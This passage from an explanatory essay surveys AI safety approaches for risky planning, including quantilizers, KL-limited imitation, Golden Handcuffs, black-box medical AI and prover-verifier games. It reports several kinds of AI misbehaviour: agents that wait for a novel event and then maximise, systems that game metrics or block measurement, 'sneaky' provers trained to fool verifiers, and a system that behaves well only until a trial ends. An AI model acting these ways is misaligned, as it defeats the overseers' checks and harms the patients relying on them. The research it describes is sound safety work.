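The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. With *q* at 10%, the quantilizer does at most 10 times as much expected harm as ordinary practice, and with *q* at 1%, at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or how they cause harm. The quantilizer reaches the bound only when all the harm is in the highest-scoring plans. If harm were unrelated to the score, the quantilizer would on average do no more harm than people do.

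### When copying people or maximising does better

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee, given certain assumptions. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets them out by splitting an action's true value into the score *U* and a hidden part that the designers left out. The hidden part must average no worse than −*k* across the actions that people demonstrate. Designers may thus forget to write down that patients should keep their eyesight, but the doctors they record must not often blind anyone. The hidden part may also be as bad as one likes for a particular action, while its benefits have a ceiling. If that ceiling is zero, a quantilizer's true value averages at least

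$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

No strategy does better than this against an opponent who can place the hidden harm wherever it does the most damage. The opponent will put all of it on the action whose probability the strategy has raised by the largest factor over ordinary practice. Once a strategy has made one action ten times as likely, it can make other high-scoring actions ten times as likely without increasing its worst-case loss, and a quantilizer does this. A strategy that takes an action people never take has no limit on its losses, because the demonstrations give no information about that action.

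Carey points out that many existing methods maximise a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behaviour, so they can end up always taking one very unusual action.

The result changes when the assumptions about the hidden part change.

| What the score leaves out | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilizer |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Full optimisation or plain imitation, whichever comes out higher |
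| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Plain imitation |

Limited harm is a reasonable assumption for a compound that researchers will test only on cells in a dish, where the worst result might be a wasted month. The true value of a maximiser's plan can then fall only a fixed amount below its score, and the high score may well justify that risk. When harm and benefit are both unlimited, as could plausibly be the case for a treatment that doctors release to the whole world, ordinary practice may include large unmeasured benefits that make up for large unmeasured harms. A quantilizer could select the plans with the harms and lose the benefits, so only copying people has any guarantee in this case.

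Carey also tried quantilizers on three computer tasks with faulty scores, using recordings of people playing. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its score measured how far right it was. In another, a simulated robot had to move forward, but it scored points for leaning. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximisers exploited the faulty score every time, and the quantilizers did better on all three tasks.

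The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. With *q* at 1%, a quantilizer clearly beat imitation at making the robot move, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. Carey notes that the systems learned from a limited sample of human play and could only approximate the top fraction of it. The best 10% of the 380 pinball recordings, for example, was 38 games.

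### Reaching rare cures also reaches rare disasters

We can't tell from the limit on expected harm how likely a quantilizer is to find a great cure. Suppose that, of the plans people might ordinarily propose, one in a million is an excellent cure, one in ten million is a disaster that scores even higher, and the rest are mediocre and score lower than both. I invented these numbers to illustrate how the choice of *q* works.

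| How the system chooses | Chance of an excellent cure | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Copies people (*q* = 100%) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| *q* = 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| *q* = 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| *q* = 1 in a million | 90% | 10% |
| Maximiser | 0% | 100% |

The top 1% of plans contains all the cures and all the disasters, so limiting the AI's choice to that group makes each 100 times as likely. In the top one in a million, a tenth of the plans are disasters and the rest are cures. The disasters score highest, so a maximiser, which takes the highest-scoring plan, picks a disaster.

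A quantilizer with a moderate *q* is safe here mainly because it rarely picks a cure or a disaster. Over most of the range, reducing *q* makes both more likely by the same factor, so cures stay ten times as common as disasters. If a disaster is more than ten times as bad as a cure is good, searching harder makes the expected result worse. If it is less than ten times as bad, the designers should reduce *q* to about 1.1 in a million, where the selection contains only cures and disasters. Reducing it further would remove cures but keep all the disasters.

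Discarding the top ten-millionth of plans would remove every disaster and leave the cures. But designers could choose that cutoff only if they knew how common disasters were, and it would work only if the score reliably ranked the disasters above the cures.

### Many choices in a row

Running a cautious system many times doesn't avoid the problem. If people carried out 10,000 plans from the quantilizer with *q* at 1%, they would have about a 63% chance of at least one excellent cure and about a 10% chance of at least one disaster. The expected ratio would still be ten cures to one disaster, and people would also have carried out thousands of mediocre plans.

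That calculation treats the plans as unrelated, so their expected harms add up. The risk can grow much faster when several actions combine into one harmful plan. Suppose a disaster takes six steps in a row, and a person takes each step 1% of the time regardless of the others. People would complete all six once in a trillion attempts. If every step scores well, a quantilizer with *q* at 10% can take each one 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in a million attempts. Each step can become at most ten times as likely, so the whole sequence can become up to a million times as likely. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

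Designers could instead apply the rule to whole plans, so that the system chooses once from the complete courses of action that people might follow. The factor of ten would then apply to the entire plan, but the system would lose most of its advantage because it could no longer improve on people at every step and combine the improvements.

### Finding plans that people can trust

All of this assumes a safe base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an AI safety forum, points out that nobody knows how to write one down. The obvious substitute is a language model trained on human writing. Designers could ask it to describe how a good person would carry out the task, but it might imitate someone who mistakenly believes he is good.

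To imitate a quantilizer with *q* at one in 1,000, designers could ask the model for 1,000 plans and keep the one with the highest score. A single plan would probably be about as safe and useful as one from a random good person. A larger sample is more likely to include the plan of an outstanding biologist at her best, but also a plan for a technology that makes pandemics easier to start, or one from a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, since the model can imitate that too. The computation needed rises in proportion to the number of plans. The post concludes that the gain is small and that designers might do better to train a bigger model.

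A reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate people at all. That advantage would apply to tasks where the base distribution really is safe and designers don't have to select very hard. A quantilizer could help a lot if one research team in fifty would find a good treatment, but much less if no team has come close. A contributor to Forethought's newsletter wrote that how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

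### Staying close to an imitation of people

AI developers already use a related limit. When they train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, they usually penalise it for moving too far from a base model that has only learned to predict text. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Here *π(a)* is the probability that the trained system takes an action and *β(a)* is the probability that the base model takes it. If the system always takes an action that the base model would take once in 22,026 times, the divergence is ln 22,026, or about 10 nats. A quantilizer's divergence from its base distribution can't exceed ln(1/*q*), because no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely.

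Limiting the KL divergence is attractive for safety because any finite limit rules out actions the base model would never take. A system that sometimes took such an action would have an infinite divergence from the base model. But developers apply the limit to a model of people, and no model can predict with certainty what people would never do. Suppose people never disable a safety alarm, but the model gives this a probability of 0.5%. A system that disables the alarm 0.5% of the time matches the model perfectly, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

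*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gap can make the limit almost useless in new situations. The proof uses an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of how people behave, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

For any program that fits everything people have done so far, there is a slightly longer one that does exactly the same until some event happens for the first time, and from then on pursues the highest possible score. Both programs fit the record of human behaviour equally well, because the event has never happened. If the additional instructions take 20 bits, the imitator has to give the longer program about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. An agent could then wait for the event and start to maximise its score, while diverging from the imitator by at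 most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. A limit of 20 nats for the agent's whole lifetime would allow this.

More data helps surprisingly little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the researchers show that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly as data is added. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous training sets. The theorem matters most if the highest-scoring behaviour is also dangerous, which they assume based on earlier work.

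They looked for a similar effect in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model, played a student, and a second system learned to play the teacher. After each reply from the student, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive the reply sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation was limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so shorter messages left room for more replies and therefore more rewards. When its divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, more silence was likely under the base model, so continuing it added very little divergence.

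With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time. Even so, the researchers doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly answers a worried student with silence. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat version about 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

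A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and no real system comes close to the ideal imitator in the proof. The experiment also left part of the theory untested, since the theorem requires a behaviour that is simple because it earns the highest score, and silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does support the claim that training can find a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and that a fairly tight limit may not stop it. Quantilizers have the same weakness if their base distribution is a learned imitation. Their expected harm is then at most 1/*q* times the imitation's, but the imitation's expected harm may be much greater than that of the people it copied.

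### Asking for help when people might refuse

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic form of imitation. The system keeps several plausible descriptions of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose a doctor prescribes drug A 90% of the time and drug B 10% of the time under one description, but 60% and 40% under another. The pessimistic imitator prescribes drug A 60% of the time and drug B 10% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%.

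If the true description of the doctor is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator is never more likely than the doctor to take a given action, and it has zero probability of taking an action she would never take. Any limit on departing from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on departing from the doctor. The system should also ask for help less often as it learns.

Nobody yet knows how to compute this kind of imitation efficiently, so the researchers couldn't test it. People would have to remain available to help. The researchers also accept that preventing radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance and offer no way to get the best possible results.

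### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximises reward most of the time but stops when its situation becomes unfamiliar. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat a very bad reward, −*L*, as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little more to gain and a lot to lose. Whenever the highest value it can expect is −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a human operator or a trusted AI system.

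Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the possibility that it will receive −*L* at every step from now on. It can expect at most

$$1 \times (1-p) + (-L) \times p = 1 - (L+1)p$$

This falls to −1 when *p* reaches 2/(*L* + 1). If *L* is 999, a 0.2% chance of the endless loss is enough to make the agent hand over.

Unfamiliar events raise *p* for the same reason they make an ordinary imitator fail. In some of the agent's possible descriptions of the world, everything goes well until a certain event first happens, and the reward is −*L* ever after. Past experience can't rule these descriptions out, and the agent has to take them seriously when the event is simple to describe. The same kind of uncertainty let Cohen's agent start maximising after a new event, but it makes this agent stop.

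Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is large enough, the maximising part of the agent will never be the first to cause a given simple event; only a mentor can be. The *L* needed for a given disaster doubles with each extra bit in its description. But a larger *L* makes the agent hand over to a mentor more readily, so it gives up more of the value of its own search.

To learn, the agent also follows a mentor at random times, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. In the long run, it does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. This is a stronger performance guarantee than copying people would give, because the agent can improve on its mentors in familiar situations.

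The proposal is still theoretical, since no computer could run the agent exactly as Ebtekar and Cohen define it, and they report no experiments. It also requires that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves, even when they take over partway through something the agent started. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop it.

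Even if designers solved those problems, the agent would treat good and bad surprises alike. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their safeguard may prevent the agent from reaching outcomes that require superhuman ability no mentor has. A cure that no medical researcher could find could be one such outcome. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, provided someone can first show that those mentors are safe.

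## The case for using plans that nobody understands

MONA, quantilizers and the Golden Handcuffs agent would all tend to miss a cure that no medical researcher could have found. Some people would rather let an AI system look for such a cure and then test whatever it finds. They argue that doctors don't need to know why a treatment works if they have good evidence that it does, and that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain.

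### Drugs that worked before anyone could explain them

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made a pure sample of aspirin in August 1897, and the company began selling it two years later, according to the review *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*. Another review, *Aspirin*, reports that people took the drug for pain, fever and inflammation for many years without knowing how it worked. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin suppresses the production of prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to all three. A rule allowing only treatments with a known mechanism would have kept aspirin off the market for 72 years, and would still exclude lithium, which doctors have used to stabilise mood for more than half a century without being sure why it works.

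Doctors had some relevant evidence about aspirin before they prescribed it, though. It is a modified form of a substance from willow bark, which people have used to treat fever and pain since ancient times. In 1763 the clergyman Edward Stone reported that willow had helped 50 feverish patients. A quantilizer that copied nineteenth-century chemists might well have found aspirin. But an AI system could propose a compound unlike anything people have ever swallowed, and doctors would have no such history to reassure them.

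In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs to defend "black box" medical AI systems, which reach answers in ways people can't follow. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. It found no consensus among them, but London repeatedly appeared in them as the leading advocate of putting accuracy first.

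London thinks people who demand explanations have in mind the wrong kind of expert, such as a structural engineer, who can calculate from well-tested laws why a bridge will stand. Medicine has no theory that complete. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the large final trials fail there, even though researchers usually had a theory about why each drug should work.

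A convincing theory can also do harm. For a long time surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. This example weakens the case for limiting AI systems to plans people can understand, because a surgeon of that period could easily have followed the reasoning for the operation and would have approved it.

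London would instead judge a system by its results. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this reasoning as a consistency argument that AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. The standard is demanding, since London would restrict each system to the task on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and he wants trials that compare it with ordinary care before doctors rely on it.

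### When an unexplained answer is good enough

Defenders of black boxes in science and engineering offer a more general rule, which compares the cost of a wrong answer with the value of a right one. Materials scientists, for example, spend many hours outlining objects by hand in images of a material's internal structure. An AI system can do this quickly, and a few misplaced pixels matter very little. If a system is right with probability *p*, a right answer is worth *V* and a wrong one costs *C*, using it is better than doing nothing when

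$$pV > (1-p)\,C$$

A system that is right 90% of the time does more good than harm on average, as long as the harm from a mistake is less than nine times the benefit of a success.

Even when mistakes do great harm, a black box may be the best choice if every alternative does worse. An unexplained treatment that kills one patient in 100 could be well worth using against a disease that otherwise kills half of patients. Refusing it also does harm, including the deaths that occur while people wait for an explanation.

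An AI's answer can also give researchers something to investigate, even if nobody can explain it yet. Researchers trained an AI system to detect diabetic eye disease from images of the retina, and found that such a system could also tell men's eyes from women's. Nobody had noticed a difference before, so researchers began to investigate what it was. People can use opaque systems this way to find things they can understand, without having to act on the systems' answers in the meantime.

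The rule about costs works only if someone can estimate *p* and *C*. When a plan is opaque, people often don't know how it might go wrong, let alone how badly, and they usually run a trial to find out.

### How a trial tests a treatment without explaining it

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which patients receive the new treatment and which receive the old one or a placebo. This makes the two groups alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else that could affect recovery, including factors nobody has thought of. If one group does better, the reason is either the treatment or luck, and statisticians can calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce a difference that large.

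Suppose a trial gives a treatment to 500 patients and withholds it from another 500, and 40% of the treated patients recover compared with 30% of the others. If the treatment did nothing, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one trial in 1,000. The calculation doesn't depend on how the treatment works, so it would be the same for a drug that nobody understands.

A trial also limits the damage from a treatment that people don't yet understand. Researchers usually begin with low doses and few volunteers, follow the volunteers for a fixed period and agree in advance when to stop. In one trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. Those people developed more lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the supplements early, without needing to know why they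 were harmful.

Rare harms are harder to detect. If none of 500 treated patients suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, because at that rate a group of 500 would have no such injuries about 5% of the time. Among a million later patients, the same rate would cause about 6,000 injuries.

Trials also become a less reliable filter when most candidates are useless. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 opaque treatments, of which 20 work. If trials pass 80% of the treatments that work and 2.5% of those that don't, 16 that work and about 25 that don't will pass. A second round of trials would remove nearly all of the useless ones, but it would take more time, money and volunteers. If experts understood the candidates well enough to discard most of the bad ones beforehand, so that 200 of every 1,000 tested worked, the first round would pass 160 good treatments and only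 20 useless ones.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations partly because trials are slow and expensive and often recruit people who don't represent ordinary patients. Explanations could help developers reject an implausible AI model before anyone spends money on a trial. They see no need to choose between testing and explaining, because medicine can use both.

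### Accuracy in testing and benefit in practice

London warned that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients benefit in other ways. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be just as lethal, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it properly. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which experts reject a program's advice even after watching it perform well, and note that people are more likely to do this when the program seems opaque.

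A less accurate system can therefore produce better decisions if people follow it more often. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. A black box is right 95% of the time, but the doctors follow it in only half of their cases, chosen more or less at random, so overall they are right 87.5% of the time. If they instead had a system they understood, which was right 90% of the time, and they followed it in nine cases out of ten, they would be right 89% of the time.

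The researchers add that doctors want different things from these systems. Some pathologists interviewed by Cai and colleagues wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine. For the second use, a doctor may care more about why the system chose an area than about how often it is right.

These are good reasons not to choose a system by its test scores alone, but weaker reasons to reject judging systems by their results. A trial could measure the health of patients whose doctors use the system, and any advice the doctors ignored would then lower the result. London asks for such trials. Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban black boxes either, and accept that they could bring substantial benefits. But they wrote in 2023 that there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems improved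 patients' health. Their argument applies mainly to advice. It is therefore more relevant to a long plan, which people have to carry out and adapt, than to a pill, which works whether or not the doctor who prescribes it understands it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. She argues that simple models often do as well as black boxes on well-organised data, such as medical records. Where she is right, people don't face London's choice between accuracy and understanding.

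Partial explanations may help even when the system remains opaque. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced it. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In other experiments, explanations have made people trust a system too much, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the task and the design.

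### Does an AI system resemble a drug?

Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, objects that a drug works the same way every time, while an AI system may keep learning after regulators approve it. This is a serious problem for London's argument, because a trial provides evidence only about the version doctors tested. Developers can lock a system so it stops changing, but Stier points out that a locked system might still draw on new kinds of data. Developers would also have to keep its data sources the same, or retest it whenever they changed.

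Stier also argues that success in a population doesn't show that a system will help a particular patient. That is true, but it applies to drugs as well. Stier thinks the gap between population and patient may be negligible when doctors understand the mechanism, but the history of breast surgery suggests that doctors can be confident about a mechanism and still be wrong.

Even a system that doesn't change can fail in a new setting. A paper that Blackman and Veerapen review describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left it unable to grade many of the images. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can check whether a system was tested on patients and conditions like their own, just as they do with a drug trial. An explanation wouldn't guarantee that the system works elsewhere. But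 Blackman and Veerapen defend black boxes only when a doctor weighs the system's answer along with other evidence, and they find the case against autonomous ones compelling.

Cinà and colleagues call the comparison with drugs misguided. Medicine already requires more understanding for some tools than for others. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because somebody has to control the ways it can fail. They also worry that AI can spread to much of the population very quickly, and argue that clinical testing alone can't prevent people from losing control of it. Rapid spread does make a hidden flaw more dangerous. A software update can reach every hospital in a country overnight, whereas a new drug usually reaches patients gradually, so doctors may notice a rare side effect before it has harmed many people.

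### From a drug to a plan

London wrote about systems that diagnose and predict, but a plan can do far more than a diagnosis or a prediction. The medical precedent supports using a plan that nobody understands only if people can try it on a limited group, compare that group with another, stop if things go badly and measure the results independently.

| Opaque plan | Does the precedent cover it? |
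|---|---|
| A new compound given at a fixed dose | Yes, for harms that appear within the trial and are common enough to detect |
| A locked system that advises doctors | Yes, in conditions like those of the trial, if the trial measured patients' health |
| A system that keeps learning after approval | Only the version that doctors tested |
| A year-long plan for preventing infections in a hospital | Mostly, if the hospital can abandon it and outsiders count the infections |
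| A vaccine that spreads by itself from person to person | No |
| A chemical reaction that alters the oceans | No |

People can test a plan even if it is too long for anyone to follow. Suppose an AI system might prevent infections in a hospital through hundreds of linked decisions that nobody can follow. A health authority could randomly assign 40 hospitals to use the plan and another 40 to carry on as usual, then compare their infection rates after a year. If the system wrote a new plan for each hospital, the trial would test the system's planning in general, and people would have to assume that its later plans were similar.

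A self-spreading vaccine is different because nobody can keep the comparison group free of it. Researchers could stop giving it to volunteers, but they couldn't remove it from people who had already caught it, so a stopping rule would come too late. The ocean reaction has the same problem on a larger scale. Laboratory experiments and computer models could provide some evidence about either plan, but people would have to judge whether the experiment or model resembled the real world, which requires some understanding of how the plan works.

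A plan can also change the measurements people use to judge it. Suppose 100 patients have a cancer and 50 of them are alive five years later, a survival rate of 50%. An AI system with the survival rate as its target could expand screening until doctors also diagnosed 100 people with tiny tumours that would never have harmed them. The survival rate would rise to 75% (150 of 200 patients), even though the same 50 people had died. The agent in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment similarly interfered with measurement by blocking the camera. Drugs can also improve a test result without helping the patient, but a system that searches for high scores is more likely to find and use ways to do this.

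Counting all deaths in the population would expose the screening trick, as long as the people who keep the count are outside the system's influence. Keeping them independent is easy when the system only designs a compound, but harder when it also manages the hospital's records or chooses which patients to admit. Unlike a drug, a capable system might also recognise that it was on trial and behave well until the trial ended. The results would then be accurate for the trial period, but people could infer very little from them about how the system would behave afterwards.

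## The case for making strong plans checkable

A trial is of little use for a plan that acts on a whole ocean, or for a system that behaves well only until the trial ends. Some researchers propose that people check such plans before anyone carries them out. Unlike MONA, which withholds reward from plans an overseer can't follow, this approach lets the AI search freely but requires it to put its result in a form that people, or weaker computer systems they trust, can check. If this works, people could use many plans that were opaque when the AI found them.

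### What makes a solution checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea on school mathematics. They call a solution legible if it is clear enough for the checker to spot any error in it, and they divide legibility into two properties.

Completeness means that the AI produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, including one that an equally capable AI wrote to fool it. An oncologist who rejected every plan would be sound, but no patient would get a new treatment. Approving every plan would let through disastrous treatments as well as good ones.

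Soundness has to cover every incorrect solution because an AI can keep trying. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad plan in 1,000. A system that wrote 3,000 unrelated bad plans would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted. Training a system to get its plans approved has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever the checker accepts. No person or neural network is perfectly sound, so the researchers looked for a checker that seldom accepted incorrect solutions after a limited effort to fool it.

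### A game between provers and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues trained the AI and its checker against each other in a prover-verifier game. The prover is a language model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct when it plays the helpful role and incorrect when it plays the misleading role, which the researchers call "sneaky". Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover.

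Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The verifier learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds, and the researchers know the right answers.
2. The prover practises both roles against that verifier, until its misleading solutions score as well as its correct ones.
3. A new verifier learns from a mixture that includes the solutions that fooled the last one.

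The misleading solutions became much harder to spot. An early one, for a problem about selling lemonade, speculated about the families of people who sell lemonade. A later one was for a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, then correctly reasons from that figure that they need four gallons and should pay $100 each. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each.

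The verifiers improved too. The researchers trained separate attackers whose only role was to mislead, and these generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attacker fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. But the researchers tried only three kinds of attack, and they know of no simple way to test a verifier against every kind.

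A verifier can also do well by recognising a style of writing, without finding any errors. In the early rounds, the two roles wrote so differently that a very small model could tell them apart by surface features. Their styles became harder to distinguish in later rounds, which forced the verifier to rely on something else.

### The legibility tax

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answers. It wrote longer and longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

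The researchers then tested both kinds of solution on people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. As training for correctness alone went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as those of the original model, which had learned partly from human-written mathematics. This surprised the researchers, who had trained the prover to produce solutions that a small language model would accept and had only hoped that people would benefit too.

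The helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. The difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to give solutions that a weaker checker can verify.

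Whether checkability is worth the lost accuracy depends on how well people check. Suppose they accept 90% of the checkable model's correct solutions and 10% of its incorrect ones. Out of 100 problems, they would act on 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones. They can't judge the other model's solutions, so if they used it, they would act on all of them, 80 right and 20 wrong. The checkable model is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. People might prefer the extra right answers for homework, but few would when choosing a treatment that could kill the patient.

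The human tests leave a large gap in the evidence. The wrong solutions in the main test were mistakes by the helpful prover, which nobody had trained to mislead. People saw deliberately misleading solutions only in an earlier pilot, with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. Their accuracy fell over the rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers suspect practice or tiredness affected the results. The problems were also easy enough for most adults to solve with more time, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well people judge work beyond their ability.

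The method also needs problems with known answers, which rules out problems like finding a cure for a currently incurable disease. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to write clear solutions where answers are known and then do the same on other problems, but they didn't test this.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might exaggerate the tax, because the prover had to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. Mathematicians usually work on scrap paper and write out the proof afterwards. The researchers suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its working into something people can check. They also worried that pressure on a model's working could teach it to hide its intentions, a risk that a separate translator would avoid.

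Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then left it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. They gave a misleading translator the right answer so that it could argue for a wrong one. They also relaxed the definition of completeness so that the AI doesn't have to be right every time, but the verifier must accept its solution whenever it is right.

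They tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The original model, before training | 9.6% |
| The solver | 57.0% |
| The solver with the translator | 56.9% |
| A prover trained by a version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. This was largely expected, because its training rewards it for keeping that answer. A translator that copied out the solver's unreadable working would be just as accurate. There is little evidence on the more important question of whether the checker can now tell good solutions from bad ones. The misleading translator needed longer to find convincing arguments in the second round than in the first, and the honest translations became shorter and better structured. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, although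 the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, so a human checker would have had plenty of errors to find.

The 22.3% exaggerates the advantage over the older game. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version of that game, which used much smaller models than OpenAI's, and is far below the 60% that OpenAI's prover reached. The older game's prover also could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee accept could be another main cause of its poor result.

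A translated plan is harder to check than a translated solution in school mathematics, where the answer is a number and anyone can see whether the translation has kept it. If an AI translated a year-long plan for preventing hospital infections, somebody would have to check that the readable version described the same actions. People could avoid this by carrying out the readable version and discarding the original. That works if the plan is a fixed list of steps, but not if one of the steps is to let the AI decide what to do next.

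The solver in this scheme is also trained on results in the ordinary way, so if its reward is faulty, it can learn the kinds of hacks that MONA is meant to prevent. The translator would then make the best case it could for a bad plan, and people would rely entirely on the check to catch it.

### Proofs that nobody follows

People can check some things without understanding them. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. If the computer accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if no person has followed the argument. People still have to trust a fairly small checking program and read the theorem's statement to make sure it is the one they wanted.

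Such a proof would pass a rule that required a reliable check, but not one that allowed only understandable plans. A real case arose on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans", said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

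OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, which gave mathematicians a reason to think the result was worth trying to understand. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the two versions. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that they don't match, because the Lean code often imposes stronger conditions on the functions than the corresponding results in the written proof do. A successful check of the code therefore doesn't show that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal, because the code does seem to contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

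This is an example of the translator's problem in research. A machine verified one argument, people read a different one, and specialists had to do more work to discover the difference.

The volume of results makes such work harder. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that, for most of the results, the model used on average about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. Some manuscripts came without Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction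 that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

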